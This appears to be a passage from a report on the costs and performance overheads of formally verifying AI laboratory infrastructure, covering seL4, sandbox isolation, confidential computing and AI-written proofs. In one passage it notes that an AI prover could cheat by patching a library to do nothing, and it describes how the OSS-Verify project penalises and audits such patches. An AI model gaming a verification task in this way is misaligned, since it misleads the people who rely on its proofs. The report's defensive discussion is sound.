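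### Does the law hold from one system to another?

In its simplest form, the law is P = cS², where P is the size of the proof, S is the size of the specification and c is a constant. If c were the same from one system to the next, a laboratory could forecast the size of a proof as soon as it had a specification. The table tests this with sizes Heiser collected, in thousands of lines. For seL4, c is 165/4.9², or about 6.9.

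| System | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | c (proof ÷ specification²) | Proof ÷ code² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| CertiKOS | 15 | 68 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| SeKVM | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Ironclad | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The constant varies by a factor of 18, while the much-criticised proof-to-code ratio varies by a factor of only four. A forecast using seL4's constant would have been 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which took 24,000; about 13,000 for CertiKOS, which took 95,000; and 84,000 for Ironclad, which took 33,000.

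Ironclad's low constant is unsurprising, because Dafny's solver automated much of the proof. Heiser writes on microkerneldude that automated verifiers may have a fivefold advantage for specifications of equal size, though he declines to call this a prediction. CertiKOS is harder to explain. Covering several processor cores may have lengthened its proof without adding much to the specification. The 1,400 lines might also exclude the specifications of its inner layers.

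In the last column, which uses the square of code size, seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM are within a factor of 1.4 of one another. Heiser notices the same pattern in a graph but dismisses it because code size does not reflect how complete a specification is. That objection is sound in principle, and agreement among three systems may be a coincidence. Still, these systems provide no evidence for Heiser's view that specification size is a better predictor than code size.

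The law is therefore nearly useless for predicting the absolute size of a proof. A specification of 2,000 lines could need 11,000 lines of proof with Ironclad's constant or 194,000 with CertiKOS's. The law is more helpful for comparing two designs of the same system, because the constant cancels out.

### Splitting a system into modules

Suppose verifying a system in one piece takes effort cS², where S is the size of its specification. If its designers divide it into k equal, independent modules, each module has a specification of size S/k and takes effort c(S/k)², or cS²/k², to verify. Verifying all k modules then takes cS²/k, which is 1/k of the original effort. A 165,000-line proof of the undivided system would shrink to 33,000 lines if the system were divided into five such modules.

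Heiser, who gives this derivation, calls it vastly over-simplified. Modules that work together need specifications of what each may expect from the others, so the total specification grows. If it grows by half, proving five modules takes 45 per cent of the original effort rather than 20 per cent. If it doubles, proving four modules takes as much effort as the original proof.

These interfaces also limit how finely it is worth dividing a system. If each of the k modules needs i extra lines to specify its interface, the total proof effort is ck(S/k + i)². This is lowest when k = S/i, which is when each interface takes as many lines as the contents of its module. Dividing the system further increases the effort.

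The formula leaves out the work of proving that the modules together meet the specification of the whole system. Very small modules also probably take more effort to prove than it implies. The smaller of the two Rust systems has a specification of only 600 lines, yet its constant is 14, compared with 2 for the larger one. Heiser suspects that the full law has linear and fixed terms, which matter most when a system is small.

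CompCert, with its separately verified passes, gives the argument some support. Its constant is 1.8, about a quarter of seL4's, though both teams used proof assistants. Compilers and kernels differ in other ways, so modularity may not explain the whole gap.

seL4 itself could hardly have benefited. Heiser defines a microkernel, half in jest, as what remains of a kernel after someone has taken out all the easy parts. Almost everything left is connected to everything else, which is why the invariants took most of the effort. Heiser doubted in 2025 that anyone would soon verify a comparable kernel for much less, and thought it even less likely that automated verifiers would manage it. That was before the AI-written proofs of 2026.

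The argument applies better to the programs that run on top of a kernel. When an agent harness, a proxy and a grader share one memory space, an error in any of them may corrupt the others. A verified kernel that keeps them apart lets developers prove properties of each one separately. The kernel itself can't be divided this way, but it needs only one proof, which every component above it can use.

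### What a change costs

The same connections that make a kernel hard to divide also make it laborious to change. Klein (2009) and Klein (2014) describe several changes to seL4 and how long it took to update the proof. A dash marks a figure the papers don't give.

| Change | Extent | Time to design and write | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | – | about 1 day each | 2–3 days each |
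| A call that combines several existing ones | One new call | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype modified, 37% added | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | – | about 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities are the extreme case. In seL4, a capability is a token that lets a program use an object, such as a region of memory. A reply capability lets the receiver of a message answer it once, and the kernel then deletes the capability. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under a long list of conditions, and the kernel's designers had restricted both operations to places where those conditions held. The new feature required the kernel to do both while passing a message.

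The team therefore had to prove the conditions on many new paths through the code. Some conditions were false on those paths, so the team wrote special-case proofs or altered the invariants, and each altered invariant needed a new proof for the entire kernel. A change to less than 5 per cent of the code required 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

Interrupts and page tables were a much bigger change, but took less proof effort for their size. They left the existing invariants almost intact. Most of the work came from new invariants, which every kernel call, old or new, had to preserve. Updating the proof took 32 per cent as much time as the team had spent on verification until then.

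The quadratic law would have been wrong about both changes. If the specification grows in step with the code, adding 37 per cent to the code should increase the proof by 88 per cent, and adding 5 per cent should increase it by 10. The number of existing invariants each change disturbed mattered more. Someone who knows the design well may be able to judge that number in advance, but it can't be worked out from line counts. On the seL4 mailing list, a member of the project called predicting the effort of a new proof "a bit of a black art".

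Verification also removes one common reason for changing software. Klein points out that a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation bugs, at least in the part the proof covers. Knowing the invariants can also simplify the code, and in one case let the seL4 developers cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### Seventeen years of seL4

By 2017 the seL4 proofs had tripled to over 600,000 lines, according to Klein and colleagues, while the kernel stayed at about 10,000. Much of the growth came from proving new properties, so it does not measure the effort of repairing existing proofs. But later changes can break the added proofs too.

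Proofs also lag far behind new features. The kernel developers test a change in an experimental version and discuss it with the verification team before adding it to the main one. In 2017, Klein and colleagues listed real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions. The kernel's mixed-criticality version is meant for machines such as cars, where critical programs must meet their deadlines even though they share a processor with less critical ones. Proofcraft (2026), a company led by two members of the original seL4 team, finished proving this version's functional correctness on RISC-V processors in June 2026. Proofcraft will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

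Moving an existing proof to another type of processor is also slow. Proofcraft announced the proof of functional correctness for seL4 on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design, in April 2024 and the integrity proof in April 2025. It completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Proofs of the same security properties had been available for an older Arm processor since 2012.

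Another improvement removed a restriction introduced for the 2012 confidentiality proof. For that proof, the team had given the kernel a fixed timetable for switching between isolated groups of programs, so before building a system, users had to decide how much time each group would get. Since June 2026, a system can load different timetables as it runs, for example one that gives virtual machines longer turns while they start.

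Proofcraft gives no person-years for any of this work. The 28 months it took to complete the AArch64 proofs were not spent on them alone, because the company is also extending the proofs to machines that run a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. Even if the labour was modest, a laboratory would have to choose between running a feature without a proof and waiting, possibly for years, for the proof.

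### Code that changes every week

Evaluation code changes for reasons that do not affect a kernel. Each new test can bring its own files, tools, setup script and scoring rule, and developers have to update the harness for new models and new kinds of task. If they make 50 changes in a year and each is like a small optimisation of seL4, updating the proof takes 100 to 150 working days. If each is like adding the new kernel call, it takes up to one person-year. If five of the changes require as much proof work as reply capabilities did, those five alone take five person-years.

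These figures are only illustrative, because they are for full functional correctness and for people who already know the proof. A laboratory could prove something narrower, such as that no output from the sandbox makes the harness run code. Rewording an error message would then not affect the proof, though giving the agent a new tool might invalidate it. Even so, at seL4's rates, each day of routine programming requires two to five days of proof work, which few teams that release weekly would accept.

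Automation already does part of the proof repair. After every change to the main version of seL4, a test suite rechecks all the proofs and identifies the parts that someone must redo. An automated verifier does more of the repair, because its solver searches for the proof steps again each time and people have to step in only when it fails.

Matichuk's tool, Eisbach, brings some of this advantage to Isabelle by letting people turn a sequence of proof steps into a named recipe. One recipe, for example, finds the list in a statement, applies induction to it and simplifies what remains. Hundreds of lemmas can use the same recipe, so if a definition changes, someone may need to fix only the recipe. Matichuk used such recipes to make existing seL4 proofs considerably shorter.

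Language models might find the missing steps without a recipe. In an early trial on 340 theorems from the seL4 proofs, GPT-4 proved about 27 per cent, but newer models have long since surpassed it. The trial was also easier than many repairs, because every theorem was known to be true. With reply capabilities, some of the conditions that the old proof needed had become false, so no search for better proof steps could have succeeded until someone decided what the kernel should guarantee instead.

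## How much slower is verified software?

A proof does not slow a program down, and it can make the program slightly faster, since developers can delete a check once they have proved that it never fails. Any slowdown comes from simplifying the design for the proof, which may leave out optimisations, and from splitting the system into isolated components that communicate through the kernel. A laboratory that runs its tests in virtual machines already accepts a similar slowdown from isolation.

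The slowdown from verification depends on the software. Every optimisation in the CompCert compiler needs a proof, so its developers have a reason to leave some out, and the programs it compiles may run slower as a result. Encryption routines are small and rarely change, so a team can feasibly prove the fast version correct. SeKVM adds a boundary between its verified core and the rest of the Linux hypervisor, which should most slow programs that often need the hypervisor.

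### Message passing on seL4

On seL4, a program that needs a service from another program sends it a message and waits for the reply. The developers aimed to be no more than 10 per cent slower than the fastest kernels of the time. According to seL4's *Performance* page, updated in November 2026, the message and reply together take 1,443 processor cycles on a 3.4 GHz Intel chip, or about 0.42 microseconds.

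The page acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) cites one from 2019, in which Mi and colleagues measured 986 cycles for a round trip on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. Neither Fiasco.OC nor Zircon is verified.

The three kernels differ in much besides verification, so these figures don't show that verification makes a kernel fast. A better baseline is the least time the hardware allows. Gernot Heiser (2024) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that seL4's message passing takes about 20 per cent longer than the processor needs to enter the kernel, save the program's state and switch to another program's memory. If so, even a perfect unverified kernel could cut the time by only about a sixth.

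### LionsOS against Linux

Most programs do more than pass messages, so tests of a whole system are more informative. LionsOS is an operating system for embedded devices, such as payment terminals, that a group at UNSW in Sydney built on seL4. The group kept each component small enough to verify later, but little of the system above the kernel has been verified yet. Its speed is still a fair estimate of how fast a fully verified version would be, unless verification requires design changes, as it did with seL4.

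In the main test, a second machine sends network packets to the system being tested, which sends them back. On an Arm board with a 1 Gb/s connection, using one core, Linux ran out of processor time at about 500 Mb/s. LionsOS handled the full 1 Gb/s with about a third of the core free, and its round-trip times were three to ten times shorter. On an Intel machine with a 10 Gb/s connection, Linux reached its limit at 4 Gb/s, while LionsOS handled the full 10 Gb/s with about 20 per cent of the core free.

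This is surprising, because every packet passes through several isolated components, and each switch between components takes 400 to 600 cycles. But a component that wakes up processes all the packets waiting for it, up to two dozen under heavy load, so one switch serves them all. Heiser and colleagues also estimated that the results would barely change if message passing took no time. When they slowed every kernel call to imitate Zircon, the system still kept up, but only just.

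LionsOS's developers attribute its speed to simplicity. Its network driver for the Arm board has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 for Linux's, and contains no layers for adapting to different uses. Earlier attempts to split an operating system into isolated parts did worse. Flux OSKit, in 1997, lost 13 per cent of network throughput, and SawMill, in 2000, lost about 18 per cent in file-system tests.

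The same simplicity made LionsOS slower with files. It does not cache directory lookups, so it was slower than Linux when a test read more than five files from the same directory. It also took far longer to close files, because Linux postpones the clean-up. Spreading the components over several cores raised processor use from 64 to 78 per cent on the Arm board and nearly doubled it on the Intel machine, because messages between cores take more processing than messages within one. The multi-core tests used a configuration of seL4 that its proof does not cover.

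All these measurements come from LionsOS's developers. Their choice of networking seems fair, because it strains their design more than any other realistic use. But returning packets unchanged needs few of the features that make Linux complicated, so a proxy that inspects requests and keeps logs would probably gain less.

For an AI laboratory, the results are most relevant to the egress gateway, which also mainly forwards traffic. They are much less relevant to the machines that run sandboxes, because the components of a LionsOS system are fixed when it is configured, and LionsOS is not yet intended for cloud servers.

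### Isolation that laboratories already use

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of about 160 servers starts some 3 million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, and for security-sensitive tasks it uses Firecracker, which creates small virtual machines with few features. So at least one large laboratory already accepts the overhead of running its sandboxes inside virtual machines.

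Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, measured that slowdown for several systems on one eight-core machine. They work for Edera, which makes a competing product. Kata Containers, in the table, also runs containers in virtual machines.

| System | Start-up time (seconds) | Calculation speed (events per second) | Web-server test (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 | 368 | 15 |
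| gVisor | 0.68 | 367 | 220 |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 | 367 | – |
| Firecracker | 2.4 | 184 | – |

Pure calculation runs at full speed in gVisor and Kata. Firecracker scored low, probably because of a configuration problem. Moore and Zenla suspect that it used its four virtual processors inefficiently, and their software offered no finer control. Firecracker's start-up time depends on what one counts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a rival sandbox, lists it at about 100 milliseconds. Moore and Zenla counted everything up to the running container, whereas some published figures cover only the start of the virtual machine.

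The web server took nearly 15 times as long in gVisor as in Docker. A web server makes system calls constantly, and gVisor has to intercept each one. According to a gVisor blog post (2021), interception took about 800 nanoseconds, while the overhead of an ordinary call was about 70. gVisor has since adopted a faster method, Systrap, which Moore and Zenla used. The graphs in gVisor's *Performance Guide* predate Systrap. The guide is about six years old, according to a reply to Junior (2026) in the users' mailing list thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*.

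In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel handles most system calls, so they avoid this penalty. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Kata and Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker did. Virtual machines can also protect a program from being slowed by others on the same machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which up to seven other programs competed for memory operations. Ordinary containers slowed down as the load grew. Firecracker was slower just after start-up, but the other programs then had no effect on it.

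Memory use may be a bigger problem than speed. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server, but only 800 Firecracker virtual machines. Huang and colleagues stress that these are not hard limits, and the two kinds of sandbox do different work. Still, a virtual machine can keep its own copy of file data that the host already holds, and it does not automatically return memory it has stopped using. In a test, DeepSeek cut memory use by 21 per cent by finding and reclaiming such memory.

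The proof covers seL4 only on a single core. For a laboratory that wanted to run its virtual machines on seL4, this limit would be a more serious problem than any of these slowdowns, since DeepSeek's servers average nearly 190 cores each. Running a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which Proofcraft is working to verify, would avoid the limit, but the LionsOS results suggest that frequent messages between cores would add a lot of overhead.

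### Confidential computing

Whereas a sandbox protects the host from the code inside it, confidential computing protects data from the host. It encrypts memory and the links between chips so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them. A laboratory could use it to protect model weights on rented servers. The protection depends on the chip makers' hardware and software, and it does not require the program running inside to be verified.

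How much confidential computing slows software varies widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on NVIDIA's B200 chips with the protection on and off. With it on, well-tuned software lost 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput, software with standard settings lost 30 to 40 per cent, and training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have an interest in a low figure.

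Engineers at Mozilla's Anonym found a larger loss on the older H100 than in the tuned B200 results. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on one H100 at a fixed request rate. Total throughput fell by 15 per cent for the smaller model and 17.5 per cent for the larger. Their paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divided the difference by the lower throughput.

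Confidential computing slows a GPU more when it switches between models, because the weights have to be encrypted each time they move to the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 that kept swapping models had 45 to 70 per cent higher throughput without this protection, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent. An evaluation team that tests many models in turn on the same GPU might see similar losses, but a service that keeps one model loaded should not.

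### How a slow component affects the whole job

Suppose a job takes time T, and a fraction f of that time is spent in components whose verified versions run s times slower. With the verified versions, those components take sfT and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. The total is T(1 + f(s − 1)), so the job takes f(s − 1)T longer. This assumes that no other work can happen while the slow components run. If the GPU can keep calculating during that time, the delay is smaller.

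Asad and Grunseid's measurements let us test the formula. On one B200, a model generating text for eight requests at once took 4.51 milliseconds for each step, which adds one token to each answer. In each step, the host sent the GPU about 185 commands, at 3.45 microseconds per command. The commands took 0.64 milliseconds in total, so f is 0.14. With confidential computing on, each command took 15.7 microseconds, so s is 4.55. The formula predicts that each step will take 0.14 × 3.55, or 50 per cent, longer, which matches the measured increase. The agreement is partly circular, because Asad and Grunseid worked out the number of commands from the measured delay.

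The same job can show how much a verified boundary might slow the work. If the GPU's driver ran as a separate component on seL4, and every command required one message and a reply, each command would take 0.42 microseconds longer. That would make s 1.12 and each step 1.7 per cent longer. Sending commands to the GPU in larger bundles, which removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing, would reduce this. If making the driver provable also doubled the time each command takes, the slowdown would be about 14 per cent. The calculations on the GPU take the same time in every case.

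For an agent test, f depends on how much time the agent spends using tools. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 programming tasks in containers, using two models. On average, tools took 13 to 24 per cent of the total time, depending on the model. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent, and the model's reasoning took 40 to 45 per cent.

In a ten-minute test where tools take 20 per cent of the time and spend half of that on system calls, f is 0.1. The half is a guess, because Zheng and colleagues did not time system calls separately. If an isolation layer makes each call three times slower, the test takes two minutes (20 per cent) longer. If it makes each call 15 times slower, roughly the slowdown of the web server in gVisor, the test takes 14 minutes (140 per cent) longer. A virtual machine should slow the test much less, although none of these measurements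 gives s for Linux tools in a virtual machine on seL4.

Tests also varied widely around the averages. Excluding start-up, the share of time spent on tools ranged from nothing to 86 per cent. If a task spent 86 per cent of its time on tools, and half of that again went to system calls, making those calls take three times as long would nearly double the running time.

Network delays matter less. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents deployed in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to answer. Starting Firecracker instead of Docker adds less than two seconds, which is at most about 0.3 per cent of a ten-minute test.

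A slower test doesn't necessarily waste GPU time, because the GPUs can serve other agents while one waits for its tools. However, the servers that run DeepSeek's sandboxes are nearly full. About 90 per cent of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor time they request, but DeepSeek packs many onto each server. If the tools needed more processor time, DeepSeek would have to buy more servers or run fewer tests at once.

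## How far have AI-written proofs lowered the cost?

In October 2026, the AI laboratory Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem announced machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, among them the compression library zlib and the encryption library OpenSSL. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in weeks. They show that 239 existing tests of these libraries never crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort, which is true of what Claude proved. The seL4 team proved a stronger property, that its kernel does everything its specification says, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable.

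### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test repeatedly feeds random bytes to software and reports any input that makes it crash. Many open-source projects maintain such tests for OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs them continuously. Each test has an entry point, a short function that receives the bytes and passes them to the library being tested. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the function might parse the bytes and then free the memory. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but even a ten-byte file has about 10²⁴ possible contents.

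*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OSS-Verify project turns such a test into a theorem. A compiler combines the library and the test into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. In C and C++ code, the compiler also adds checks that stop the program whenever it accesses memory it should not, so an error that might have gone unnoticed becomes a crash. A tool then joins the program to a mathematical description of RISC-V and of how Linux runs a process. The result, which requires no handwritten specification, is a precise statement that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude has to prove that statement in Rocq, which checks the proof.

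"Ends normally" rules out endless loops and failed assertions as well as memory errors. Some tests compress their input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a test always ends normally therefore proves that decompression recovers the data.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement about the patched program for Claude to prove. This makes cheating easy, since a library patched to do nothing cannot crash. The project therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

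Proving things about machine code takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base, although machine code is longer than the C code and much harder to read. The seL4 team needed two extra person-years to connect its proof about C to the compiled kernel, a step that a proof about the compiled program doesn't need. The method also works for any language that compiles to machine code, and developers don't have to rewrite anything. RISC-V is a convenient target because its few, regular instructions are easier to describe mathematically than those of the Intel and AMD processors in most servers.

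The least serious limit of the theorems is the 64 MB bound, a setting that someone can raise before repeating the proof. The description of Linux covers only single-threaded, static programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time and contain their own copy of all the library code they use. Most people run these libraries on other processors and load them dynamically, so the program that Claude proved safe is not quite the one they use.

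The tests also call, on average, only 22.1 per cent of a library's functions, according to Lim and colleagues, who examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. Each test typically calls functions in one fixed sequence, so a proof about a test that reads from a file once does not cover a program that reads from it twice.

### 391 lines of C

The proof for the JSON parser cJSON takes some 630,000 lines of Rocq to cover 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines in the library's core and find that the test calls 6.5 per cent of its functions, so the 391 lines are presumably the ones the test can reach.

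Part of the length comes from the machine code. A typical program in the project has 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Those 391 lines of C would hardly produce 18,000 instructions, so most of the program is probably start-up code, the standard C library and checks that the compiler added. The proof has to cover all of this code.

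OpenNET puts the whole collection at about 180 million lines, an average of 750,000 per test. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines for the same project, which would average more than four million per test. The 180 million figure is more believable because the higher average does not fit the length of a typical proof.

The seL4 team produced about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, cJSON would have taken 42 person-years and the whole collection 12,000. No team would have written such a long proof for 391 lines of C. A person who notices the same argument in forty places states it once as a general lemma, because writing it forty times is tedious. A model has much less reason to do so, and since Rocq checks every line, nobody has to read the repetition. A laboratory therefore can't use the close relationship between lines and labour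 that researchers found in the seL4 proofs to estimate what an AI-written proof will cost.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long.

### What a proof costs in tokens

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. Claude used over 100 million tokens per proof, and their cost depends on the mix of token types. An agent re-reads its entire working context at each step, but the provider caches that text, charging a fee to store it and then very little to read it back.

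Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $20 per million tokens it writes, $5 per million it adds to the cache and $0.20 per million it reads back (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Writing a token costs 100 times as much as re-reading one. The table applies these prices, and those of two other Claude models (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5*), to 100 million tokens. The splits between written, cached and re-read tokens are assumptions.

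| Share re-read from cache / added to cache / written | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | $45 | $80 | $87 |
| 85% / 5% / 10% | $242 | $324 | $584 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | $2,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

The first split resembles ordinary agent work, in which most of the bill is for reading from the cache, as Vonk notes. But it leaves only a million tokens for writing. At ten tokens a line, a proof of 600,000 lines needs six million, unless the model wrote scripts that generated much of the text. The second split allows ten million for writing, enough for the proof and some failed attempts, and seems the best guess. The third is far too pessimistic if the 100 million tokens include any reading.

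The total might also leave out repeated reading of the same text. If the model wrote its ten million tokens in steps of 1,000 and re-read 100,000 tokens of context at each step, it would have read a billion tokens from the cache, for $200, and the proof would have cost $425 instead of $242. A few hundred dollars per proof is therefore a reasonable estimate, though "over 100 million" tokens is a minimum and some proofs surely took much more. At $242 each, all 239 proofs would cost about $58,000.

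The price also depends on the version of the model. With the second split, the same tokens cost 25 per cent less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a saving of 40 per cent on typical work, because the newer model also needs fewer tokens. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads on its Fable model by three-quarters. Any dollar figure for an AI-written proof will soon be out of date, and so far the outdated figures have been too high.

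Reusing proofs could save as much again. The project's programs all contain code from the same standard C library, and Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across such shared parts as a future improvement. If half of a typical proof concerned shared code, proving that code once would almost halve the cost of verifying the whole collection.

However, labour probably cost more than tokens. The report on OSS-Verify lists fifteen authors. If each spent two months on it, they would have spent 2.5 person-years in total. At the roughly $140,000 per person-year that the seL4 team used in 2014, that labour would have cost $350,000, or almost $1,500 per proof. Anthropic's researchers surely earn more. Part of this work, such as describing RISC-V and Linux mathematically, will not need repeating, so the next 239 proofs should take less labour.

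When people wrote the proofs, projects before 2026 mostly took 0.3 to 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. At that rate, 391 lines would cost $16,000 to $71,000, which is 70 to 300 times the estimated price of the tokens but only 10 to 40 times the price with labour included. Even the smaller range overstates the savings from AI-written proofs, because most of the earlier projects proved much more than the absence of crashes. Comparing prices per line of proof would be more misleading still. A line cost about $9 in the seL4 project and costs about $0.0004 here, but that difference of more than 20,000 times mostly reflects how many lines the model writes.

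For an AI laboratory, the cost of repeating a proof may matter more than the cost of the first one, because even a new compiler version can invalidate a proof about machine code. At $242 per proof, a laboratory could prove a component of this size from scratch every week for about $12,600 a year.

### Signal's encryption

The absence of crashes is a convenient property because it is the same for every program. Security properties differ between programs, so somebody has to write them down for each one. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a security proof for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

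Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents found the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement mentions over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The two may count different things, but the discrepancy hardly matters here because neither figure indicates how much effort the work took.

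The share of the code base that people had to review is a more useful figure, and Schock puts it at about one per cent. If this refers to the Lean text, it is still tens of thousands of lines, compared with 4,900 for seL4's abstract specification. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 100 hours for every 10,000 lines. The agents' work can become much cheaper without shortening this review.

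DeepMind also tested whether its specification was strong enough. In a copy of the code, it restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is a good test because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the bugs, but two bugs are a small sample.

As with the open-source libraries, the proof does not cover everything that users run. EconoTimes reports that it concerns a test program for sessions and messages between two people, not all of Signal's code library. Still, it is the 2026 result closest to what a laboratory would want for its own credentials or model weights, because the theorem is about keeping secrets and not only about whether the software keeps running.

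### From RISC-V to ordinary servers

Few laboratories run their sandboxes on RISC-V. In mid-September 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started using AI models, guided by human experts, to write proofs about programs for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. By the end of October they had a first result, which Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* as probably the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 program under Linux.

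Moving from RISC-V to x86 adds a great deal of work. Most Linux programs on x86 use glibc, a version of the standard C library with separate, heavily optimised code for different processors. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library that OSS-Verify used on RISC-V. Leip gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text, which has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl. The glibc version that runs on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

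Zellic's theorem covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Any run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. But the theorem does not rule out a crash during start-up, and it assumes one processor model, a kernel that never refuses a memory request, and no outside interference. Like OSS-Verify's theorems, it covers only static, single-threaded programs.

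Six weeks is very little time to develop a new mathematical model of x86 and complete a proof of this kind. However, Zellic's first published result covers far less software than OSS-Verify, and Leip gives no figures for tokens or labour. The result shows that the method is not limited to RISC-V, but it does not show what the method costs on a real server.

### Kernels and compilers

Linux has about 51,000 times as many lines of code as the verified part of cJSON. If cost grew in proportion to size, a similar proof about Linux would cost $12 million in tokens. If cost grew with the square of size, as the study of the seL4 proofs would suggest, the proof would cost $630 billion. Nothing published in 2026 shows which estimate is closer, because AI-written proofs have so far covered only small programs.

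A kernel also differs from a fuzz test, which starts with fresh memory, handles one input and ends. Programs can make system calls to a kernel in any order for months, and each call leaves the kernel in a state that affects the next call. The prover therefore has to find invariants, as the seL4 team did.

Lim and colleagues built a test of this harder kind. For each of their 29 libraries, an AI agent wrote a program that turns its input bytes into a sequence of calls to the library, in any order the library's documentation allows. On average, these programs call 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the fuzz tests. The program for cJSON calls every function. A proof about such a program would cover every correct use of the functions it calls.

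But nobody has yet published such proofs. Lim and colleagues released the programs in November 2026 as a challenge to others, and they expect the proofs to be much harder because a model would have to discover the invariants itself and prove them about machine code. Their research group has worked on fuzzing for a decade and is proposing an alternative to OSS-Verify, so it has some reason to emphasize the gap. But the argument about invariants is sound, and the experience with seL4 supports it. Models' results on this challenge will be better evidence about kernels than many more proofs about fuzz tests would be.

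Self-contained parts of a kernel are easier to verify. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code inside the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format, which is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash. The proof was feasible because decompression turns input bytes into output bytes and depends on little else in the kernel.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes another such part. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel after an automatic check that they are safe. The check is conservative and rejects some safe programs, so researchers have proposed that users supply a proof of safety for a small checker in the kernel to examine. Keel is a verified version of that checker, written in C with its proof in Lean. It replaces about 5,000 lines of unverified code, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs, and it runs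 1.3 times faster. Whatever share of the work AI did, Keel shows that a team can add a verified part to Linux without verifying the rest, though the rest stays in the trusted computing base.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made forecasts about verifying compilers and Linux, with a caveat about specifications that AI systems write themselves. The evidence on Linux since then consists of parts like these two. OSS-Verify and Zellic have made verifying compilers less urgent, because their proofs are about machine code and so don't depend on the compiler.

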